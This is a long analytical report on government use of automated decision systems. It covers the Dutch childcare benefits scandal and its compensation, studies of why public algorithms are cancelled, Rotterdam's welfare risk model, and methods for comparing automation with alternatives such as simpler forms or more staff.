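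The way the government funded fraud control gave the office a reason not to look for its own errors. According to Amnesty, the tax authority had to justify its data-driven methods by recovering enough money to cover their cost. By that measure, the €11,520 wrongly taken from a mother counts as a success, and a more careful official brings in less. A no-go criterion based on the share of selected parents who had done nothing wrong would have given the office a reason to look for its errors. It would have worked only if the office had also applied the law proportionately, because under the strict reading almost anyone with a missing receipt counted as correctly selected.

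### The inquiries, the resignation and the fines

In July 2020, parliament appointed a committee of its own members to investigate. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, published on 17 December, concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and that parents had for years had no chance of proving their innocence. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing a law with little room for leniency and the courts for upholding its harshest reading. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The same parties later formed a new government, again with Mark Rutte as prime minister.

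After the report, the cabinet admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or dual nationality. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch, so its citizenship factor cannot directly explain why they were more likely to be investigated. They must have come to the authority's attention through other risk factors or the officials themselves.

*Blind to People and the Law*, the February 2024 report of a second parliamentary inquiry, examined the government's wider policy on fraud. *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2024), a motion put to parliament, summarised the inquiry's conclusion that public bodies had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment when they used data to fight fraud, and had suspected certain groups more often than others. The committee warned that a new benefits scandal could happen tomorrow. That October, in *Vragen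 van het lid Stultiens*, the member of parliament Stultiens (2024) asked the prime minister why it was taking so long to prevent one. The government had by then set up a public register of algorithms, which helps with the secrecy but does not make the law less severe.

The regulator fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine for the blacklist. Both fines were paid by one part of the state to another, and together they come to less than a thousandth of what the government has since spent on putting things right.

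### Compensation

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, out of nearly 70,000 who had applied. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to questions from its finance committee, puts the cost up to then at about €6.9 billion and the available budget at €11.6 billion. The full budget equals about €265,000 for each recognised parent, but the average parent has received about €40,400 from the main assessment. About 60% received the minimum of €30,000. The rest of the money goes to further damages, debt relief, help for children and former partners, and running the operation.

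Correcting the mistakes has been slower than making them. The compensation agency initially turned down 14,805 parents whom it later recognised as victims after a full assessment. Courts have ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

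The agency finished almost all the main assessments by the end of 2025. Parents with greater losses can claim additional damages, and more than 20,000 of an expected 26,000 had done so by June 2026. The committee that originally handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to quicker routes. It aims to compensate every parent by the end of 2027. One of those routes, a foundation set up with Princess Laurentien's help, was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needs to reach 675, according to the Dutch news report *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026).

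Who the victims are is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost the benefit because they had supposedly not answered the office's letters. Some received compensation because the office could not show that it had written to them. Palmen told parliament that the mailing records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the question would mean reassessing everyone,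 which she has refused to do, so the true number of victims may never be known.

The cost to the state could still rise. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of a parent caught up in the scandal. On 3 December, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions about the ruling to the state secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). The target for the end of 2027 covers only the parents.

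## When and why do governments cancel automated systems?

Robodebt ran for more than four years and the Dutch childcare model for about seven before governments switched them off. Researchers who have collected examples of other cancelled systems report that governments usually cancel a system only after it has gone live and outsiders have objected. They may miss systems that governments dropped earlier, because they can collect only cases that became public.

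### Before or after going live

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Between February and September 2020, the team, based at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, asked researchers and campaigners in these countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites for more. They then studied 12 of the systems in depth and interviewed 23 people.

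Of the 61 cases, governments cancelled 3 systems during investigation or development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after the system had gone live. In the other 18 cases they banned or suspended a technology in advance. Redden and colleagues take it as a sign of care that almost half of the cancellations were pre-emptive, but the share is that high only if the 18 bans count. Many of the bans concern facial recognition. A city council that forbids its police to use the technology has not turned down a particular proposal, and some of the police forces may already have tried it through Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches. Without the bans, 31 of 43 cancellations, or 72%, came after the system had gone live.

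Chappidi and Singh found a higher share using the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents involving algorithms and AI in companies as well as governments. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its notes on the responsible organisations' responses for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and read the 143 matches. They removed entries that did not involve AI or where the system had not been abandoned, which left 91 abandoned systems. Organisations had stopped 77 of these (85%) after deployment, and about 5% each at the proposal stage and during a pilot.

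Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned, again both public and private. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after deployment. The count is generous because it includes any product that at least one user has dropped. For example, it includes PredPol, which forecasts where crimes will happen, although only some police departments gave it up. The team also searched the AIAAIC Repository for cases, so their result doesn't independently confirm the 85%.

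### What the record leaves out

Chappidi and Singh point out that projects that end early get fewer resources and less formal documentation, and that the people who worked on them find them harder to remember. Partly for these reasons, early refusals seldom become public, so the published collections overstate the share of late cancellations.

Nobody knows how much the database's 85% figure overstates the share of stops that come after deployment. Even if that share were only half, the database would still show 85% if late stops were a little under six times as likely as early ones to be recorded (85 ÷ 15). If only 30% of all stops came late, they would have to be about 13 times as likely to be recorded to produce the same figure. Even that is plausible, given how much attention a system attracts when it wrongly accuses thousands of people.

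Chappidi and Singh's practitioner survey offers some evidence on the missing cases. Its 28 respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned. Only one, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, was abandoned at the deployment stage. The others ended at points ranging from the first formulation of the problem to retraining the model. The survey has too few cases, most of them probably from companies, to provide a corrected figure for governments, but it suggests that practitioners often report early stops when asked.

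The respondents also described five projects, including a system to detect disease outbreaks, that they thought should have been abandoned but went ahead. Such cases are as hard to see from outside as quiet refusals. The respondents may be wrong about these projects, and the survey includes only their accounts.

None of these collections show how often governments cancel systems, because nobody knows how many systems governments have. Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases are about 4% of the incidents in the database, which covers recorded controversies, not all systems. The Data Justice Lab's search ended in September 2020, before public bodies had begun to use language models, and 32 of the 61 systems it lists are for policing, half of them facial recognition.

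### The reasons for stopping

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision, so one system can appear under several headings. On average, they recorded between two and three factors per system.

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
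| Legal action | 19 |
| Government's concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

The most common factor is a government's own doubt about whether the system works as intended. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out PRECOBS, software that predicts burglaries, and asked outside researchers to evaluate it. The state decided in 2019 not to continue. Illinois stopped using a tool that scored children for the risk of serious harm, reportedly because it was prone to error and because its stark predictions, including the likelihood of a child's death, alarmed people. Los Angeles County gave up a similar tool for a reason related to purchasing, which was that officials could not see how each piece of information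 affected a family's score.

In nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action, city councils passed legislation banning facial recognition or predictive policing, often after years of campaigning. The other ten were legal challenges. Eight of these had succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the government dropped the system before a judge could review it. Lawyers tend to bring cases they expect to win, so the 80% success rate may not show how a typical challenge would fare.

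The way Redden and colleagues searched affects the reasons they found as well as the timing. Because they found many of their examples through the press and campaigners, both were likely to turn up often as factors. The figure for effectiveness is less affected by this, but it depends on what governments said, and officials may find it easier to announce that a system did not work well enough than to admit that it was unfair or illegal. Chappidi and Singh describe a university case in which critics accused Stanford's language model Alpaca of spreading misinformation, but the spokesperson who explained its removal mentioned only the cost of keeping it online.

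The incident database and the survey give almost opposite pictures of why organisations abandon automated systems. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 abandoned systems in the database, and a lack of resources in only 4. Practitioners in the survey mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as unsuitable data, a model that performed badly, or too little money, time or expertise. The sources probably differ because they cover different parts of the process, with people outside an organisation noticing harm and people inside noticing problems such as unusable training data. Ethical and practical problems are sometimes connected, as in Italy, where an algorithm for assigning teachers to posts was so poorly built that nobody could evaluate it properly.

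Some practical obstacles were also visible long before the project stopped. Two respondents had trouble establishing the correct answers for the model to learn from, but their organisations abandoned the work only when they were training or evaluating the model. A public body could save months of work by checking at the start whether it has reliable records of what it wants to predict.

Cancelling an automated system can leave the original problem in place. Officials in Boston used an algorithm to plan school bus routes so that pick-up times would be fairer across neighbourhoods, an aim that the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, called admirable. The officials had not consulted parents, who were surprised by the new times and protested, and the plan was withdrawn. The old, unfair timetable stayed in place while officials and parents worked on new schedules.

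### How outsiders get a system stopped

Where outsiders bring a system down, the process tends to go through the same six phases, according to Johnson and colleagues:

1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm. The city of Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before the public knew.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to their home care.
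3. Dissemination: critics take their findings to the press, to social media or onto the street.
4. Dialogue: the organisation responds, perhaps by denying the problem, and the two sides argue in public or in court.
5. Decision: the organisation repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, unless a court or legislature decides for it.
6. Death: the organisation switches the system off and deals with the consequences, or fails to.

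The phases can repeat or overlap, and a campaign may skip some of them. The Missouri case shows that critics can reach the diagnosis phase before a system is in use if someone tells them about the proposal, but most critics find out later.

The organisations using automated systems made most of the decisions to abandon them, but often under pressure. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story, Oregon's human services department announced the end of a four-year pilot of a tool that scored reports of child abuse. Courts and regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care budgets, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement.

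Stopping a system late also leaves past decisions to deal with, and most of the organisations did not reopen them. Arkansas cut the home care hours of people with disabilities based on an algorithm whose results no one in the state could explain. Getting rid of the algorithm took three years. The state then paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, while hundreds of others who had lost care got nothing. Some abandoned systems have since come back in another place or under another name.

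This account fits campaigns better than it fits officials who refuse a proposal on their own initiative, because an official who says no at the start does not need the first four phases.

### Three refusals before full use

Three of the systems that the Data Justice Lab studied in depth were meant to find children at risk. All three projects ended before the systems were in regular use, but for quite different reasons.

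In 2012 New Zealand's government began to explore a predictive model that would use benefit and child protection records to score children for the risk of abuse or neglect. In 2015 officials proposed to test it by scoring newborn babies and waiting two years to see which predictions came true. Anne Tolley, the Minister of Social Development, stopped the plan with a note that these were children, "not lab rats". She objected to the design of the test, in which officials would have known that a baby had a high score and done nothing about it. The objection is serious, but helping families with high scores makes any model of this kind harder to check, because if no abuse follows, nobody can tell whether the help worked or the prediction was wrong. Testing the model on old records can avoid this problem, since the outcomes are already known and no one has to withhold help. Redden and colleagues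 praise the minister for responding to critics before the model could do any harm.

Gladsaxe, a Danish municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to identify vulnerable children before anyone had reported a problem. Its model gave each family points, for example 3,000 if a parent had a mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. The municipality needed an exemption from the usual rules to combine these records. Politicians, academics and journalists objected to the surveillance of ordinary families, and in 2018 the national government decided not to pursue the model. The need for an exemption helped the critics, because Gladsaxe had to explain its plan to people who had no stake in it.

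Hackney, a London borough, had more freedom. From 2015 it worked with private companies on the Early Help Profiling System, which combined data from several services to identify families who might need support from social workers. The council decided in 2019 not to continue, saying that the quality of the data varied too much for the system to produce useful insights. The local newspaper, the *Hackney Citizen*, emphasised that the council had profiled families without their knowledge. Both may have mattered, but only the first is documented as the council's reason. Hackney stopped only after a pilot, and it took four years to find out that its data were not good enough.

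In the first two cases, a minister or a national government outside the team that wanted the project could block it. Hackney had to judge its own project, and did so only after trying it.

### Rotterdam's late stop

For about four years from 2017, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to invite to an interview. Officials held these interviews periodically to check that payments were still correct. The consultancy Accenture helped to build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018.

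Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its code, and also the training data, which the city released by mistake. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, relationships, ability in Dutch and caseworkers' personal impressions. Its 500 decision trees each sorted people with up to nine questions about them, and each new tree corrected errors left by earlier ones. The model converted the sum of the results into a score between 0 and 1. Officials investigated around 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year.

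According to the city's internal evaluation, the model was 50% better at finding irregularities than choosing people at random. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 random checks would find 200 irregularities, 1,000 checks chosen by the model would find 300, and the other 700 people would have been called in unnecessarily. An AI ethicist whom Lighthouse consulted called the model "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh, but chance was an easy baseline for the city to choose. Its audit office complained more generally that nobody evaluated whether algorithms did better than the older methods they replaced.

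That complaint comes from *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report published in April 2021 by the city's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam. The auditors also found that responsibility for the model was poorly organised and that the people it selected could not know what part it had played. They warned that some of the information the model used, such as low literacy, could stand in for ethnic origin and bias the results. The municipal executive (the mayor and aldermen) accepted all six recommendations.

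The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) urged the city council to go further and stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this was lawful. In the national parliament, Bouchallikh and Bromet (2021) put questions to the government in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* and pointed out that the project was still labelled a pilot after four years. Because it selected about a thousand people every year, the project had in practice already gone live.

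The city first tried to repair the model. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists a selection of the 315 indicators, compiled from an alderman's letter of August 2021 that also showed what the city had removed that year. The city had removed sex, spoken Dutch and psychological problems. It had kept the number of children, a mother's age when she had her first child, and age, which had by far the greatest influence on the score. Removing the openly sensitive indicators does not solve the problem if others carry much the same information.

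Rotterdam put its welfare model on hold around the middle of 2021. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found bias it could not eliminate. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the resulting article, gave a different but compatible explanation, that the Dutch government had commissioned an external review that criticized the model's ethics. The city explains its reasons most clearly in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register. It had looked into an improved model but stopped development because it could not rule out that the information used was linked to nationality or origin. Amsterdam also found bias in its own welfare model, Smart Check, during a pilot.

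Even the date of the stop is uncertain. The city's register gives February 2022 as the end date, but Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter from the executive to the council, gives 2021 as the year the city last used the model. Van Schie and colleagues open by dating the stop to 2023 and presenting it as a response to the Lighthouse investigation, although their own table shows the model in use until 2021. The investigation appeared in March 2023, so it cannot have caused the city to stop using the model. It may have influenced a second decision that June, when the executive told the council that it had paused work on a successor. Anyone who counts the reasons for cancellations from published accounts faces this problem, because such accounts can easily credit the most visible critic.

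The executive also denied that the model had branded anyone a fraudster. It argued that the interview was a routine check, which staff conducted in the same way whether the model or a random draw had selected the person. This is a fair point about the interview, but some groups still faced more checks than others, and more checks uncover more errors. Lighthouse found that even small errors had led to benefit cuts, demands for repayment or the end of someone's benefits. It showed that the model gave higher scores to parents, young people, women and people with poor Dutch, but it lacked the data to show whether these groups made more mistakes.

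Rotterdam could switch the model off without much disruption because its income consultants had always carried out the checks themselves and the city already had other ways of choosing whom to invite. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Een pakkans van 100%* (2023), the executive assured the council that it used no algorithms in fraud investigations either. But the document lists two sources for these investigations, and one is the automatic matching of the city's files with those of other government bodies through a national data exchange called the Inlichtingenbureau. Other Dutch municipalities list their use of that exchange in the register as an algorithm.

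## How can automating be compared fairly with not automating?

Rotterdam compared its welfare model with choosing people at random, although its auditors wanted to know how algorithms performed against the methods they had replaced. A fair comparison also includes remedies that need no model. A public body can do most of this comparison before buying anything. It defines the problem, lists possible remedies, measures the baseline, sets its no-go criteria and only then decides. The order matters because a body that starts with a product tends to look for a problem to fit it.

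### From the problem to the decision

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at a US public agency that, according to an AI developer there, started with the product. Managers had suggested several places where an algorithm might fit, and eventually asked for a model that would find fraud nobody yet suspected. The developer struggled to work out what problem the managers wanted to solve. The model would also have referred more cases than the agency could investigate.

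Srinivasan and Laird want agencies to start with a problem that their own data or conversations with the public have confirmed, and to set a measurable goal for solving it. If too many benefit applications contain errors, the best solution might be to drop a rule that applicants keep misunderstanding. They offer a starter list of alternatives to common uses of AI. Instead of a chatbot, for example, an agency could offer a menu of questions or write better help pages. They say that agencies should also consider non-technical solutions, but nearly everything on the list is technology. It leaves out hiring people and simplifying the rules, which a benefits office should probably consider first.

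Measuring the baseline is hard because an office knows how many errors its staff find but not how many they miss. To estimate the total, it has to thoroughly check a random sample of applications, including ones nobody suspects. If 5% of applications contain an error, a sample of 1,000 will turn up about 50, though chance could easily make it 37 or 63. An office with 10,000 applications would therefore estimate between 370 and 630 errors in total. That range is wide, but most offices have no estimate at all. Amsterdam did measure a baseline for its Smart Check model.

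Checking what a system flags takes less work. Kawakami and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before it realised that over 90% of the flags were false. A careful review of a hundred flagged cases would have exposed a problem that large.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 500 contain errors. Staff select 700 applications for a closer check and find 280 of the errors. They miss 220 and check 420 people whose applications are correct. A vendor offers a model that would flag 1,000 applications and find 350 errors. It would miss 150 and wrongly flag 650 people.

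The vendor can truthfully advertise that the model finds 25% more errors than the staff do. It finds seven times as many as random selection, which would find about 50 in 1,000 checks. But it also flags 43% more people than the staff do, and a smaller share of its flags are right (35%, against 40% for staff). The 300 additional checks find 70 more errors but wrongly flag 230 more people, or about 3.3 for each extra error.

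This comparison still favours the model, because it gives the model 300 more checks. The office should also ask how many errors its staff would find if they checked 1,000 applications. If the extra 300 checks turned up at least 70 errors, the staff would match the model without software. The office can also limit the model to 700 flags. If the model then finds more than 280 errors, it is better at choosing which applications to check. Both tests need applications whose true state the office knows, so the random sample is useful here too.

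Whether 3.3 additional false flags per additional error is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A phone call about a missing payslip is a small nuisance, but a suspended payment, as in the Netherlands, can lead to a family losing its home. The office needs to choose its limit before it sees the results. If its limit is three, the model narrowly fails.

Now suppose an official notices that many of the 500 errors come from one confusing question on the form, and that a simpler form would prevent 150 of them. For the table, suppose also that staff still catch 56% of the remaining errors and the model still catches 70%, and that each wrongly flags as many people as before.

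| Option | People flagged | Errors found | Errors missed | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, old form | 700 | 280 | 220 | 420 |
| Model, old form | 1,000 | 350 | 150 | 650 |
| Staff, simpler form | 616 | 196 | 154 | 420 |
| Model, simpler form | 895 | 245 | 105 | 650 |

With the simpler form, the staff miss 154 errors, almost the same number as the model misses with the old form, and they wrongly flag 230 fewer people. The simpler form also weakens the case for buying the model. With that form, the model finds only 49 more errors than the staff and still wrongly flags 230 more people, or 4.7 for each additional error found.

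The form's advantage depends on which errors it prevents. If staff would have caught all 150 anyway, they will still miss 220, and the form only saves them 150 corrections. If the form prevents only errors that staff overlook, they will miss only 70. The office can find out which errors the form prevents by trying it on some applicants, which costs little.

The table leaves out the best argument for the model, which is that it saves staff time. If staff spend ten minutes reading each application to decide which ones to check, the model would take over about 1,670 hours of work a year. Its 300 extra checks, at two hours each, would take 600 hours, leaving a net saving of about 1,070 hours before counting the cost of the software. An office with a long queue might reasonably choose both the model and the simpler form, if it has decided that shorter waits for everyone justify the additional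 false flags.

### Better predictions or more staff

A different comparison arises when a body uses a model to choose whom to help. It can then spend its money on better predictions or on seeing more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out how the two compare. They measure a programme's value as the share of the worst-off people whom it reaches. In their basic model, where outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, this share depends on three quantities:

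- how much of the population staff can see;
- how much of the population counts as worst-off;
- how much of the variation in people's outcomes the model explains, from none (0) to all of it (1).

Suppose an employment office wants to reach the fifth of jobseekers with the worst prospects, can see a fifth of all jobseekers, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation. By the formula, the office would reach 43.6% of the people it is looking for. Improving the model until it explains 45% of the variation would raise this share to 54.4%. Keeping the old model but hiring enough staff to see two fifths of jobseekers would raise it to 69.0%. The gain from hiring is about 2.4 times the gain from the better model, so hiring is the better choice unless it costs more than about 2.4 times what the better model costs.

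Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call this figure the prediction-access ratio. They prove that, for small improvements, it is at least 1 whenever the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and staff can see no more people than the target group contains. Extra capacity then helps at least as much as better prediction. Most current systems explain about 20%. Better prediction matters more when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the office can see exactly as many people as it wants to reach. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results, although they do not neatly fit the bell curves assumed in the proof. Larger improvements favoured extra capacity even more.

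Even perfect predictions cannot make up for a shortage of staff. If an office wants to reach the neediest 5% of people but has the staff to see only 1% of people, a flawless model still leaves out four fifths of those in need. This analysis assumes that seeing someone unnecessarily does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for a fraud investigation, where seeing more people also means wrongly flagging more of them.

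### Questions that the numbers leave out

A model can do better than the alternative in such a comparison and still be a bad idea, perhaps because it would be illegal or nobody at the agency could maintain it. Srinivasan and Laird propose that agencies test any AI proposal against four criteria, each with its own questions and red flags.

*Evidence* means proof that this particular system works for this task, and works better than the alternatives. It is a red flag if the agency can name only general benefits of AI or has not asked the people affected what they need.

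*Data quality* covers whether the data are accurate and representative, and whether the agency may lawfully use them. Srinivasan and Laird warn about information people gave for another purpose, and about stand-ins for things the agency cannot observe, such as using a family's contact with public services to judge how stable the family is.

*Organisational readiness* depends on whether the agency has staff who can question a vendor, money for years of maintenance and a procedure for taking the system out of use. Serious objections from the employees who would work with the system count against readiness.

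Assessing *risk* means working out how much harm the agency would tolerate and whether it can keep the system within that limit. Some risks, such as breaking privacy law, rule out a system however much harm the agency would tolerate.

These criteria lead to different kinds of refusal. A lack of trained staff usually means "not yet", while an illegal use of data means no. Srinivasan and Laird let each agency decide how to combine the answers. They also have agencies assess the AI system first, then assess the alternatives by whatever method they already use for technology. This makes the comparison uneven. The model faces a heavier burden of proof than the simpler form, but agencies can also end up with extensive evidence about the model and none about the form. Liu and Xiao's *Yea or Nay* proposes judging public AI projects by the established steps of policy analysis, which could put both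 options through the same procedure.

Kawakami and colleagues focus on the discussion before the decision. They developed their guidebook with 32 people from four US agencies and three advocacy groups, including managers, developers, frontline staff and community advocates. It contains 132 questions: 52 about goals and intended use, 38 about society and law, 18 about data and modelling, and 24 about how the agency would run the system. A facilitator chooses the topics and participants, holds a workshop on some of the questions, and writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments.

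In one of the questions, participants imagine that the tool improves its chosen outcome perfectly, and then say what problems this might cause elsewhere. The question would have helped the managers who wanted to find unsuspected fraud, because a perfect model would have given their investigators more cases than they could handle. Frontline staff are often the ones who can answer it, but some told Kawakami and colleagues that social workers may not feel able to speak up in front of other staff. They suggested that social workers meet separately first and bring their concerns in writing.

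Kawakami and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, so that agencies would not treat them as a checklist. The drawback is that no particular answer ends a project. They also dropped a plan to require participants to reach a consensus, which the people they consulted considered impractical. Somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead, and the no-go criteria that Srinivasan and Laird recommend would help that person more than another discussion.

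Nobody has shown that either method changes decisions. Srinivasan and Laird report no trial. Kawakami and colleagues refined their questions with the people who would use them, but they did not observe an agency making a real decision and say that this research is still necessary. The agencies planned pilots, and the project page describes the guidebook as a work in progress. The researchers' partner agencies were probably more open to the idea than most, since only five of the 19 agencies they approached replied. Newer methods are also unproven. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) offers a scoring system with thresholds, but nobody has tested whether the thresholds suit a real organisation. An agency can still use a list of sensible questions without such proof, but it should be more careful with a formula that turns the answers into a score.

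### Should a public body predict what people will do?

The model in the worked example looks for existing errors, which an official can confirm by checking the file. Other systems predict future events, such as whether a parent will harm a child. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that public bodies should presume such systems to be illegitimate. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This definition excludes Robodebt, which followed fixed rules, and the Dutch childcare model, which looked for incorrect applications.

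Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight with serious consequences for people. They identify seven flaws:

- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A judge who sets a high bail because a score predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely.
- Developers predict what they can measure. Courts care about crimes, but the data record arrests, which also reflect where the police patrol.
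- The people a tool scores may differ from those in its training data. Developers built one pre-trial tool from 1.5 million US cases, but in some places that use it violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead to too many detentions.
- Some outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A simple formula with two facts about each defendant did almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for US courts that had 137.
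- Errors fall unevenly. If recorded reoffending is more common in one group than in another, a score that means the same for both groups cannot also wrongly flag both at the same rate.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the promised saving.
- People adapt to the score. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys favoured patients who would gain the most years of life, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect it.

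Wang and colleagues want developers to prove that a tool avoids these flaws, instead of leaving critics to prove harm each time. The standard is higher where a government makes the decision, where people cannot go elsewhere, where the consequences are severe and where the decision imposes a burden. A tool that selects families for investigation meets all four conditions. As alternatives, they suggest simple categories that officials can explain, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or making the resource less scarce. They do not want to ban every such system, and they accept that one may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

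Supporters of prediction rightly reply that officials make predictions too. A social worker who decides which reports of abuse to investigate also guesses about the future from incomplete records, and several of the seven flaws apply to that guess. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased. They found some evidence of every flaw in all eight systems, although much of it is partial or comes from similar tools. But a count of a system's flaws does not show whether staff would do better without it.

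A randomised trial can compare the two fairly. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran one with a sample of 4,681, in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. The workers saw risk scores for a randomly chosen group of households, and families that were reported again stayed in the same group. *Better Together* reports 29% fewer hospital admissions for child injuries when workers had access to the scores than when they worked alone, and an improvement in equity. Hospital admissions are a good measure here because they do not depend on the agency's own decisions.

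In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo evaluated 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months in Northampton County in the US. When supervisors saw a score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more often went into foster care, while little changed for the others. Injuries and later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. The fall in reports is harder to interpret than the fall in injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the reported household.

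These trials count against a blanket rule that agencies should never use AI to predict social outcomes. Srinivasan and Laird list child abuse risk among the outcomes that AI is inherently bad at predicting, and they treat any attempt to predict social outcomes as a red flag. An agency that followed this advice strictly would have rejected the tool that Grimon and Mills tested. A score can be wrong about many individual families and still improve decisions if staff are wrong more often without it. But the trials tested scores that advised staff, so they do not support letting software decide alone. They also did not compare the scores with hiring more caseworkers for the same money. The results don't carry over to fraud checks, where a high score leads to an investigation and no services.

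Supporters of automation can also point to delay. If 10,000 applicants wait eleven weeks for a decision and a tool would cut this to four, refusing the tool adds 70,000 weeks of waiting in total. A count of false flags leaves this out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms appeal most to institutions already short of resources, and that removing the algorithm does not fix the shortage. A backlog is a strong argument for whatever shortens the queue, whether software, temporary staff or a simpler rule, but it is little reason to adopt a tool that only predicts who will misbehave.

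### Which refusals survive better models

Some reasons for refusing a system, most clearly inaccuracy, become weaker as models improve. A public body that rejected a language model in early 2025 because it misread too many files should test a current model before refusing again for that reason. It helps if the body recorded the date, the test and the error rate when it first refused.

Lower error rates do not always reduce the work of checking by as much. Suppose a model summarises 10,000 case files, and the number of summaries with errors falls from 1,000 to 50. The office is much better off, but it does not know which 50 are wrong. If an error could make someone lose their income, an official still has to compare every summary with its file, and will probably do so less attentively after the first few hundred correct ones. The work falls substantially only if the office can tolerate the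 remaining errors or has an easy way to find them.

Better models may also bring only modest gains in predicting what individuals will do, partly because some relevant facts are unrecorded and people sometimes act on impulse. How far the case against prediction weakens depends on how critics state it. In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract they published in 2024 they wrote that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms". A tool that delivered the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency would answer the second criticism.

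Greater accuracy alone cannot make up for a missing legal basis, though a change in the law could. A modern model could estimate someone's fortnightly pay far better than Australia's Robodebt scheme did, but the result would still be an estimate, and the government would still have needed evidence that the person had earned the money. The same applies when a body is not allowed to use its data for a new purpose.

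Untidy records are a weaker reason to refuse automation than they were, because language models can read letters and case notes that older software could not use. But no model can recover a fact that nobody wrote down, and if the records are biased, a more capable model may reproduce the bias more exactly. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, want public bodies to ask early on whether the data suit the task, since problems like these can make a tool unjustifiable.

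Some people also object to automation for reasons unrelated to performance. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems, including one that decides who is eligible for government programmes. People who rejected a system were more likely than those who accepted it to argue from a rule, such as that a human ought to do the work. The sample came from a paid online panel, and the pattern covers all ten systems in the survey, so it is weak evidence about benefits offices in particular. But a lower error rate would not resolve such an objection, and a body that consults the public should expect to hear it.

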